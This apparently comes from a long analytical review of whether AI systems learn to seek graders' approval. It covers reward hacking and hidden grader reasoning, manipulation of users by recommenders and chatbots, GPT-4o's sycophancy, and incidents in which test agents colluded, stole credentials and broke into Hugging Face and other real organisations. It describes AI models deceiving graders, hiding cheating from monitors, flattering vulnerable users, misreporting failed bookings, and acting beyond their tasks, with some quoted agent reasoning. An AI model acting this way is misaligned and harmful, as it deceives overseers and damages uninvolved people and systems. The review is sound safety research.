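### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

Reading a model's written reasoning would take much less work as a way to find out whether the model is trying to satisfy the grader. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two of the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of their responses. They took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took some of those actions without openly reasoning about the grader.

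Training can widen this difference. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. The paper recommends against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

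The penalty made the model less likely to write about cheating, but the experiment doesn't show that the model decided to hide anything. A habit of leaving the subject out would produce the same result. Either way, a monitor can't tell from silence alone whether a model is ignoring its grader or has been trained not to mention it.

### Signs of the grader inside the network

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in both the written reasoning and the network's internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes examples from early in training, in tasks that did not mention grading. When a user asked the model to schedule a social media post, it wrote a list of things that "the grader probably checks". When another user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed, the model speculated that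 the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date, and did not ask what the user meant.

Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model, which also misled users less than earlier models did. Anthropic still considered the examples concerning because they implied that the model, at that earlier stage, put "the appearance of task success over actual task success".

Anthropic looked for thoughts that the model didn't write down, using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and 50 points within each. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader, though some of those prompts had mentioned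 grading. The descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic doesn't trust the tool to give precise rates.

A model can think about a grader without acting on that thought, so a better test is to suppress the thought and see whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one later model, reports such a test. The researchers identified patterns of activity associated with being graded and weakened them while the model worked on coding tasks whose graders were relatively easy to exploit.

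In its messages to users, the model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, but its code and overall approach stayed mostly the same. This is good evidence that some of the model's habits depended on an internal representation of grading, and that these habits earned reward. In the heating example, the assistant would be adding reassuring remarks for the manager's benefit without changing its research.

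Grader awareness rose during training on these easily exploited tasks, much as the grader gap rose in the o3 run. It was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. Anthropic then rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, which reduced the three habits considerably but grader awareness only a little. Something besides grader awareness must therefore have contributed to the habits. Anthropic measured all this on a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one, and did not think the findings called the released model's alignment into question.

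### When the developers allow the cheating

A model's beliefs about what its developers want may also affect what it learns from a reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pre-trained model knowledge of ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and the training could also make it severely misaligned in other ways. Researchers call this misalignment "emergent" because nobody had trained the model to behave badly in those ways.

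Telling the model during training that cheating is allowed can reduce this spread. The instruction doesn't change the reward, and the model may cheat just as much, but cheating no longer means defying its developers. Højmark and colleagues say this works by narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what they reward. They call it a partial remedy because a model trained this way can still generalise badly.

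If this explanation is right, the harm from a flawed grader depends partly on whether the model knows the grader is flawed. An assistant that sincerely believes managers want invented references has learned something false about managers, but one that invents references to earn a 9, knowing managers would object, has practised acting against their wishes.

Højmark and colleagues suggest using their measurement to catch the second case early. If the grader gap jumped during training, the grader might have begun to reward something the model regarded as unintended. Developers could then look for the flaw while the cheating was still rare, though nobody has yet shown that the gap would rise soon enough to help.

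## Do systems learn to work through the people who judge them?

The o3 checkpoints tailored their work to what they believed a grader wanted, and treated those preferences as fixed. When the grader is a person, a system can also raise its score by changing what that person believes or likes. People first worried about this with recommender systems, which choose the articles, videos and posts users see, and later with chatbots.

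### Influence with and without a plan

Suppose the heating assistant sometimes ends a report with the line "I have checked every figure". Managers who read it check less themselves, miss more errors and give higher scores. Training strengthens whatever produced the line, so the assistant comes to write it every time, even if nothing in the assistant represents a manager. This is reinforced influence. In planned influence, the assistant writes the line because it predicts that the manager will be less careful after reading it.

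If the assistant added the line because it predicted the line's effect on the reader, it would stop as soon as it learned that the next reader distrusted such assurances. If it added the line out of habit, as in the earlier example of adding charts, the behavior would fade only with further training. But a habit can look like a plan when it depends on cues. The assistant might add the line only for managers who write hurried messages, because only those managers rewarded it. It would then treat people differently according to how easily the line sways them, without predicting its effect on anyone.

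A system can also change people as a by-product of what it does. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish this case from the others. By their definition, a recommender exploits its influence if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change users' preferences. Reinforced and planned influence both meet that definition, so meeting it is not evidence of a plan. To demonstrate planned influence, researchers must show that people changed, that the system's behaviour depended on a prediction of the change, and that no simpler explanation fits equally well.

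### Recommenders that could gain by changing their users

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by making better predictions. It can also make its users easier to predict, by changing their interests or by driving away users whose clicks it predicts poorly. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if acting on it would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it were absent. A recommender that learns only from immediate clicks gets no feedback on how today's articles affect tomorrow's readers. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the designers reward the same thing.

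One demonstration used a small game in which an agent cooperates or defects in each round, and its reward depends on both its current action and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect every time, and agents trained in the simplest way did. Krueger and colleagues then trained many such agents side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Those that happened to cooperate started the next round better placed, so they scored well and the process copied them. Each agent's policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting,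 so the selection process produced this cooperation without any agent planning ahead.

The researchers used the same method on a simulated news site. Selection made the recommenders more accurate, and it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had written this drift into the simulation, where showing an article always raised a reader's interest in its topic, so the experiment is evidence about learning algorithms but not about real readers. A proposed remedy moved each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its influence. This worked well in the game but not on the news site.

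Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender whose behaviour looks much more like a scheme. It offered each user 30 political articles in turn, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The most left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for either of the others. Based on studies of social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. With left-wing users, the recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their views and the second quarter showing them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. It then got more clicks on left-wing articles because the users had become more attached to them.

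Suppose seven right-wing articles raise this user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%, the highest the simulation allowed. Showing each of the seven reduces expected clicks by 0.3, or 2.1 in total. Over the last 15 recommendations, the higher chance adds 15 × 0.35, or 5.25, expected clicks.

The recommender used Q-learning, so it could learn by trial and error that showing right-wing articles at that stage led to more clicks later, without representing the user's opinions at all. The policy exploits its influence by Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, since there would be no reason to show those articles if they changed nobody. A person who did the same thing would almost certainly have planned it, but reinforcement is enough to explain the recommender's policy.

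A change in users' tastes does not show that the recommender gained from it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users under two recommenders, one that maximised long-term engagement and one that considered only the next choice. The first drove users' preferences towards a single point. The second did so to a lesser degree, although it ignored any later benefit from changing them. For comparison, the researchers estimated how preferences would have developed under random recommendations. They also noted that the extent of manipulative influence in real systems had not yet been measured.

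### Field experiments on real users

Later experiments with real people have mostly measured whether recommendations change opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. As described in an earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage, then chose more videos from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted towards the view they had just seen. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their attitudes.

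This is good evidence against quick radicalisation by recommendation. It is weaker evidence against slow influence, because the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* reports that participants watched for only 23 minutes on average. The design also doesn't cover people who are unusually easy to sway, and a system could gain from influencing them even if the average effect were close to zero.

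*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports a longer experiment on the social network X, did find a change in political attitudes. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Party allegiance and hostility between the parties did not change detectably.

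Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss influence the algorithm has already had.

The order of posts can also affect feelings towards political opponents. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a ten-day experiment in which moving hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 participants changed how warmly they felt towards the other party. The researchers chose the ranking, so the result shows that ranking can influence people, but not that a recommender learns to influence them.

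The X experiment did use a real company's algorithm, and it answers the first question by showing that people's opinions changed. But it provides no evidence that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because they changed opinions. The feed also increased engagement, but that could be because people enjoyed the posts, whether or not the posts changed their minds. A system that ranked posts by the response it expected them to get would produce the same pattern if conservative posts drew more responses.

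A deployed recommender can prolong a change in its users' behaviour that something else caused. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a content-moderation campaign for the public good. The campaign temporarily changed what users did. The recommender learned from this and rearranged their feeds, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. The researchers compared users and categories of content to distinguish this adaptation from simple persuasion or novelty. The recommender and its users changed each other, and ordinary updating on recent behaviour explains the recommender's part.

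A platform could test for more than this by training two recommenders, one on users it had itself influenced and the other on users whom different recommenders had served the day before. If only the first learned to change people's tastes, the benefit it got from changing them would have reinforced that behavior. Showing that the recommender planned its influence would require a further test of what it predicted about those users.

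### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Language models add a more direct route, since the text a person judges can also contain arguments for accepting it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

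For the reading task, a reward model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences between chatbot answers provided the reward. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed each problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, at three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from before or after training. After training, accuracy had barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but approval had risen.

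| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise. The evaluators hadn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model's false arguments were more consistent and cited more believable invented evidence. Its programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

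Training these models did, then, change the judgments of real people. But the models had learned from automatic rewards and received no feedback from the evaluators. A style that scored well with a reward model, or code that passed simple tests, also happened to work on people with similar weaknesses, so the models could do this without predicting an evaluator's beliefs.

Another result fits this reading. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier that had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than chance on their own model. Perhaps their model did not represent its wrong answers as deceptive, though the classifier may have relied on the wrong pattern.

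Later work gives reason to doubt that ordinary training produces even the reinforced effect at this size. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story either. A model trained this way can still learn to sound right even though it cannot learn to answer correctly. When the researchers reran the original reading set-up with general preferences, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

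They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. In another run, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text alone cannot explain the original result. Their measure counted reward hacking only when accuracy fell, so it would miss a model that became more persuasive without its accuracy changing.

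Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They found that the experiment's code for the programming task had cut off the text of about a third of the problems and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 result still shows that a model can learn to convince people of wrong answers when it is rewarded without having enough information to be right, but it is no longer good evidence that this happens in a competently run training process.

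### Learning which users to flatter

A model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge its answer, but it often knows a lot about its user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training directly on users' approval. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

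In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use or theft. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model soon learned to encourage them. The researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model learned to encourage those users and gave the rest suitable advice. It could identify the gameable users from background information in the conversation, which described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the researchers removed explicit descriptions of gullibility.

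A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose gameable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and sound advice 30% of the time, while for other users the rates are 10% and 70%.

| What the model does | Average approval when 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 69.2% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 70.4% |

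Targeting adds only 1.2 points to the average, so it would be hard to spot in overall ratings. But it triples approval in conversations with gameable users without lowering it in other conversations. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the change.

In a booking task, the model learned to claim success when its booking tool had failed, because users could not see the error. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Blocking one path shifted the training towards another, although the method found new behaviour only by randomly sampling responses and reinforcing those that earned approval.

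The model came closest to working through a person in simulated conversations with users who were undecided about something risky, such as trying cigarettes. If the user went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the dangers, which made users more likely to go ahead. Its advice therefore affected its reward through the user's decision. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

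The study showed that training can make a model's behaviour depend on how open a user seems to influence. All the users were simulated, so it did not show any real person's judgment changing. A rule such as "encourage users who sound dependent" would explain the model's behaviour even if the model did not predict how users would react.

The researchers looked for evidence of a plan by letting the model reason privately before replying. The model nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, though it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. The researchers concluded that training had distorted the model's reasoning so that it justified whatever had earned reward. Because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, they drew no firm conclusion about the model's intent.

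A better test would keep the cue but reverse what it predicts. The model could talk to a user who sounds just as dependent, but whose history shows that they complain whenever a chatbot encourages them to drink. A model that planned for approval would give this user sound advice, whereas one that responded to the cue would keep encouraging them to drink. Language models can steer people when told to, as GPT-4 did when Ward and colleagues asked it to make a user say "banana". But the results from these small 2024 models do not settle whether training on approval leads models to steer people unprompted.

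### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

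In OpenAI's early assessment, the flattery came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Together, they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so in general. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

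This happened in a product with 500 million weekly users, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation would be that training on approval can push a model towards pleasing people. The diagnosis is tentative because OpenAI did not report retraining the model with each change removed in turn. It also did not report measuring whether the flattery changed users' beliefs. People may have rated agreeable answers highly because they already liked agreement, and training may have reinforced those answers. That explanation is consistent with everything OpenAI described, and nothing in its accounts suggests that the model predicted how flattery would affect anyone.

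Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The standard tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update largely because of the users' response.

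## Do systems leave their task to reach a passing score?

GPT-4o could raise its ratings only through what it wrote to users. An agent that runs programs for days has many more ways to pursue a good score, and some of them are well outside its task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents that joined the attack were trying to learn how the test would be scored.

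OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August and let three outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, examine the agents' records. They came from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had argued in 2022 that training favours systems that do whatever their graders score highly.

### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves it broke in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and copied private code and data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about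 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Most of the tasks behind this activity may have no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

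According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of its tasks the flaw doesn't allow a break-in at all. That is more than the 22% of tasks that no model has solved, some of which may still be solvable. If the estimate is right, models probably found some of the other flags by routes the designers didn't intend.

### A strict scorer that did not exist

The agents had flags almost from the start, and within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into its target. They could have submitted those flags and passed because, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never checked how an agent obtained its flag.

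The agents didn't know this. Their instructions warned that they would fail if they used anything but the specified flaw. From the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that a "causal" scorer, as they called it, would read the record of each run to see where the flag came from. An agent that had already seen its flag expected the scorer to disqualify it for that alone.

The agents set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to satisfy it, and this search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during the busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30.

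OpenAI instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, since the record of an earlier attempt might contain both an answer and details of how it was scored. But an agent that already had its flag had little use for an answer alone.

That detail makes the incident unusually informative about what the agents were trying to do, because several possible aims would lead to different behaviour once an agent has the flag.

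| What the agent wants | What it does once it has the flag |
|---|---|
| To break in through the specified flaw | Keeps working on the flaw, or reports that the task is impossible |
| To have the flag | Submits it and stops |
| To pass, believing that the scorer is strict | Looks for a way to make the scorer accept the flag |

The large projects that took most of the agents' effort match the last row. The strict scorer didn't exist, so its rewards cannot have trained the agents to satisfy it. The agents acted on a belief about grading, as did the o3 checkpoints that broke a promise when they thought the grader wanted the task finished. Part of what the agents did could still be explained by a general habit of hunting for hidden information whenever they get stuck on a task.

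The systems' understanding of the scorer was also incomplete. Many tried to make their records look like those of an honest solution but seemed to make no effort to disguise their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read.

Researchers could test the score-seeking explanation by truthfully telling the same model that only the flag counts. An agent that is seeking a passing score should then submit its flag and stop, while one that searches for information out of habit might continue. Wijk and colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to the main model.

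### Graders, security systems and people

Both investigations found that the agents aimed their deception at automated graders, with little aimed at people. Wijk and colleagues add that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. The agents' clearest attempts to mislead people were harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious files.

This is weak evidence that the agents had scruples about deceiving people, because they expected a machine to score them.

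None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, another saw no way to reach anyone, and some told the other agents instead. The agents may have stayed silent because they wanted only to pass and had nothing to gain by raising the alarm, or because they had never learned to raise one.

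Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such doubts rarely changed what an agent did, although one refused to take part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

A veto is harder to explain as score-seeking. One agent had found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked the other agents for consent. One of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped it.

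The agent that objected had itself found the stolen credentials and the technique that first let the others into Hugging Face's servers. It seems to have had a rule against manipulating people but not against breaking into their computers. An email might have worked, so an agent that cared only about passing had some reason to send it. Such an agent might also have held back to avoid making the owner suspicious, but this agent's reasoning was about whether the contact was proper.

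### Why they left their tasks

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It also found that the research model had earned reward in training for similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the environment where OpenAI kept the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which its tools didn't allow, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. Both agents earned reward, which reinforced this behaviour.

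OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. It also found that probing of systems outside the task became more common in one of those runs. The target, Hugging Face, had already been involved in a similar incident in May, when an agent in a training run used a stranger's exposed credential for the site to look for a missing file.

Reward in training is the best-supported explanation for the agents' readiness to leave their tasks, because OpenAI identified the rewarded behaviour and found that it increased. This evidence is still a correlation, and the model was presumably becoming more capable over the same period, so it may have cheated more because it was better at finding ways to. Retraining it without the exploitable tasks would help to separate the effect of reward from the effect of capability.

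OpenAI had also trained this model to work for a long time, and it rarely gave up. The longer an agent could reason, the more likely it was to find and join the others. Persistence explains why agents were still trying after days without success, but an agent can look just as persistently for a legitimate solution.

The agents looked for other ways to pass because their tasks were impossible. Honest work could not produce a passing score, so an agent that only wanted to pass would prefer any route with some chance of success. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what the same agents would do with tasks they could solve.

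So many agents joined because they had been trained to collaborate. OpenAI had taught its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents also improvised ways to communicate when the tool was unavailable, and training reinforced this. Over one run, the overall rate of unauthorised contact stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious forms, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

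One agent's discovery was enough to redirect hundreds of agents that were in contact. Wijk and colleagues found that about 20% of the agents then in contact were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% joined soon afterwards.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs so that the others would learn about the scorer. This fits badly with Redwood Research's expectation that separate copies of a fitness-seeker would tend to be selfish.

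Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and recruiters used this to argue for volunteering. One agent that still had much of its budget hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that expected to be disqualified had little to lose by helping, but that didn't give it a reason to help. If it had cared only about its own score, it would have been indifferent.

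The less an agent gives up by volunteering, the less it needs to care about the others to do so. Suppose an experiment ends the agent's run but raises the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 200 others, which adds two passes on average. An agent with a 2% chance of passing gives up 0.02 passes on average, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than 1% of its own. For an agent with a 50% chance, the threshold is 25%. Sacrifices by agents that thought they had already failed are therefore evidence of some concern for others, but not necessarily much.

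At least one agent with better prospects put its own run first. It had invented one of these experiments and was about to submit work that included its own version. Minutes before submitting, it removed the experiment because it judged that it was more likely to spoil its run than to help.

Concern for others may not have been the agents' motive. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined, only 21 mentioned helping the others as a reason. Agents received requests worded as assignments, and one that had promised to run a risky experiment reasoned, "We should obey collective." A model that has learned to take work from a coordinator may treat such a message as part of its job. It may also have come to treat the group's success as its own task. The records don't show which explanation is correct.

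### What OpenAI's production setup changed

OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in its products. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions from its coding product could cut this behaviour to less than 1% of the baseline rate. Those instructions tell the model to stay within bounds.

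The setup doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency to leave the task depends heavily on context. A model whose goal is to do what its developers ask would respond this way, but so would a model whose goal is to satisfy its grader, if it took the instructions as a sign that leaving the task would lower its score.

When a single discovery can spread, a hundredfold reduction in each agent's chance of making it helps a great deal, but it may not be enough with thousands of agents. Suppose 10,000 isolated agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out that the others can then use. At least one will almost certainly find one. If each agent's chance falls to one in 100,000, the probability that any of them does is still about 10%.

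### How far the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, most of them very long. They left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The copies made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators couldn't rule out that some of the copies had lied, and didn't have time to check the counts of motives closely.

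OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so that part of the explanation relies on OpenAI's account of its own models.

The agents' actions, as well as the reasons they wrote down, are evidence that they were interested in the scorer. They spent days on projects to investigate or fool it when they could already produce their flags. Those projects would have made little sense if the agents had wanted only the flags.

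### How often frontier agents cheat

Cheating on a smaller scale is common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute, defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach a goal by a shortcut. An AI monitor searched the records of hacking tests in which nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Every model had tried to cheat in some of its runs.

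The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a cheating rate of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* reports 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) gives 475 runs per model, so these rates correspond to about 67 and 37 runs. If the runs were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

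More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than less capable ones. AISI concludes that training, and not only raw capability, substantially affects how much a model cheats. This counts against a simple prediction that cheating rises with capability. However, more capable models can solve more tasks honestly, so their overall rate of cheating could stay steady even if they were more likely to cheat when stuck. To find out, researchers would have to compare models on tasks that none of them can solve.

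AISI came across one such task by accident. A faulty configuration had made it impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

Asking models about their cheating did not reliably reveal it. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often had not mentioned it. Cheating also makes test results harder to use, because a pass may reflect a shortcut instead of the skill the test was meant to measure. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

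These rates don't measure how often agents aim to satisfy the grader, because searching the internet for a solution is a sensible shortcut both for an agent trying to get the flag and for one trying to pass.

### Other attacks on real people and companies

In late July, AISI had its own incident, which Christiano later cited in his lectures. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In ten of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The report's figures imply that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%).

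In this incident, the agents did try to deceive people, including the software maintainer in Christiano's example. One would expect this contrast with the Hugging Face incident if agents deceive whoever is in their way. But the two incidents mostly involved different companies' models, which may also differ in how readily they deceive people.

Impossible tasks explain only part of this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without leaving the permitted scope. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still left the permitted scope. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to avoid social engineering.

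The Hugging Face attack also led Anthropic to review its past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. That rate is a poor measure of the models' willingness to attack, because few runs led them to a real target. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

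Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter to the company. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model had changed another company's internal systems. According to Shepparton News, Meta said that Irregular, an outside testing company, had given the model internet access by mistake. Irregular had also built the tests in Anthropic's incidents, so the two disclosures are not independent evidence of how often test environments fail. They do show that more than one developer's models have behaved this way.

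In all these tests, the model's task was to find a flag. Finding it was also the measure of success, so these attacks don't show whether the models were aiming to get a passing score or to finish the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with one another or tried to hide what they had done.

Anthropic at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude in the prompts that Claude had no internet access, and Claude appeared to mistake real systems for simulated ones. After further study, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

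Part of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points in the original records, with some details changed. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
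| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| An explicit statement from the user that access was prohibited | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. Under the notice, most of the remaining actions only read pages or data. Claude Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Stronger hints that it was not in a simulation made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it gave up the attack only when the evidence was unambiguous.

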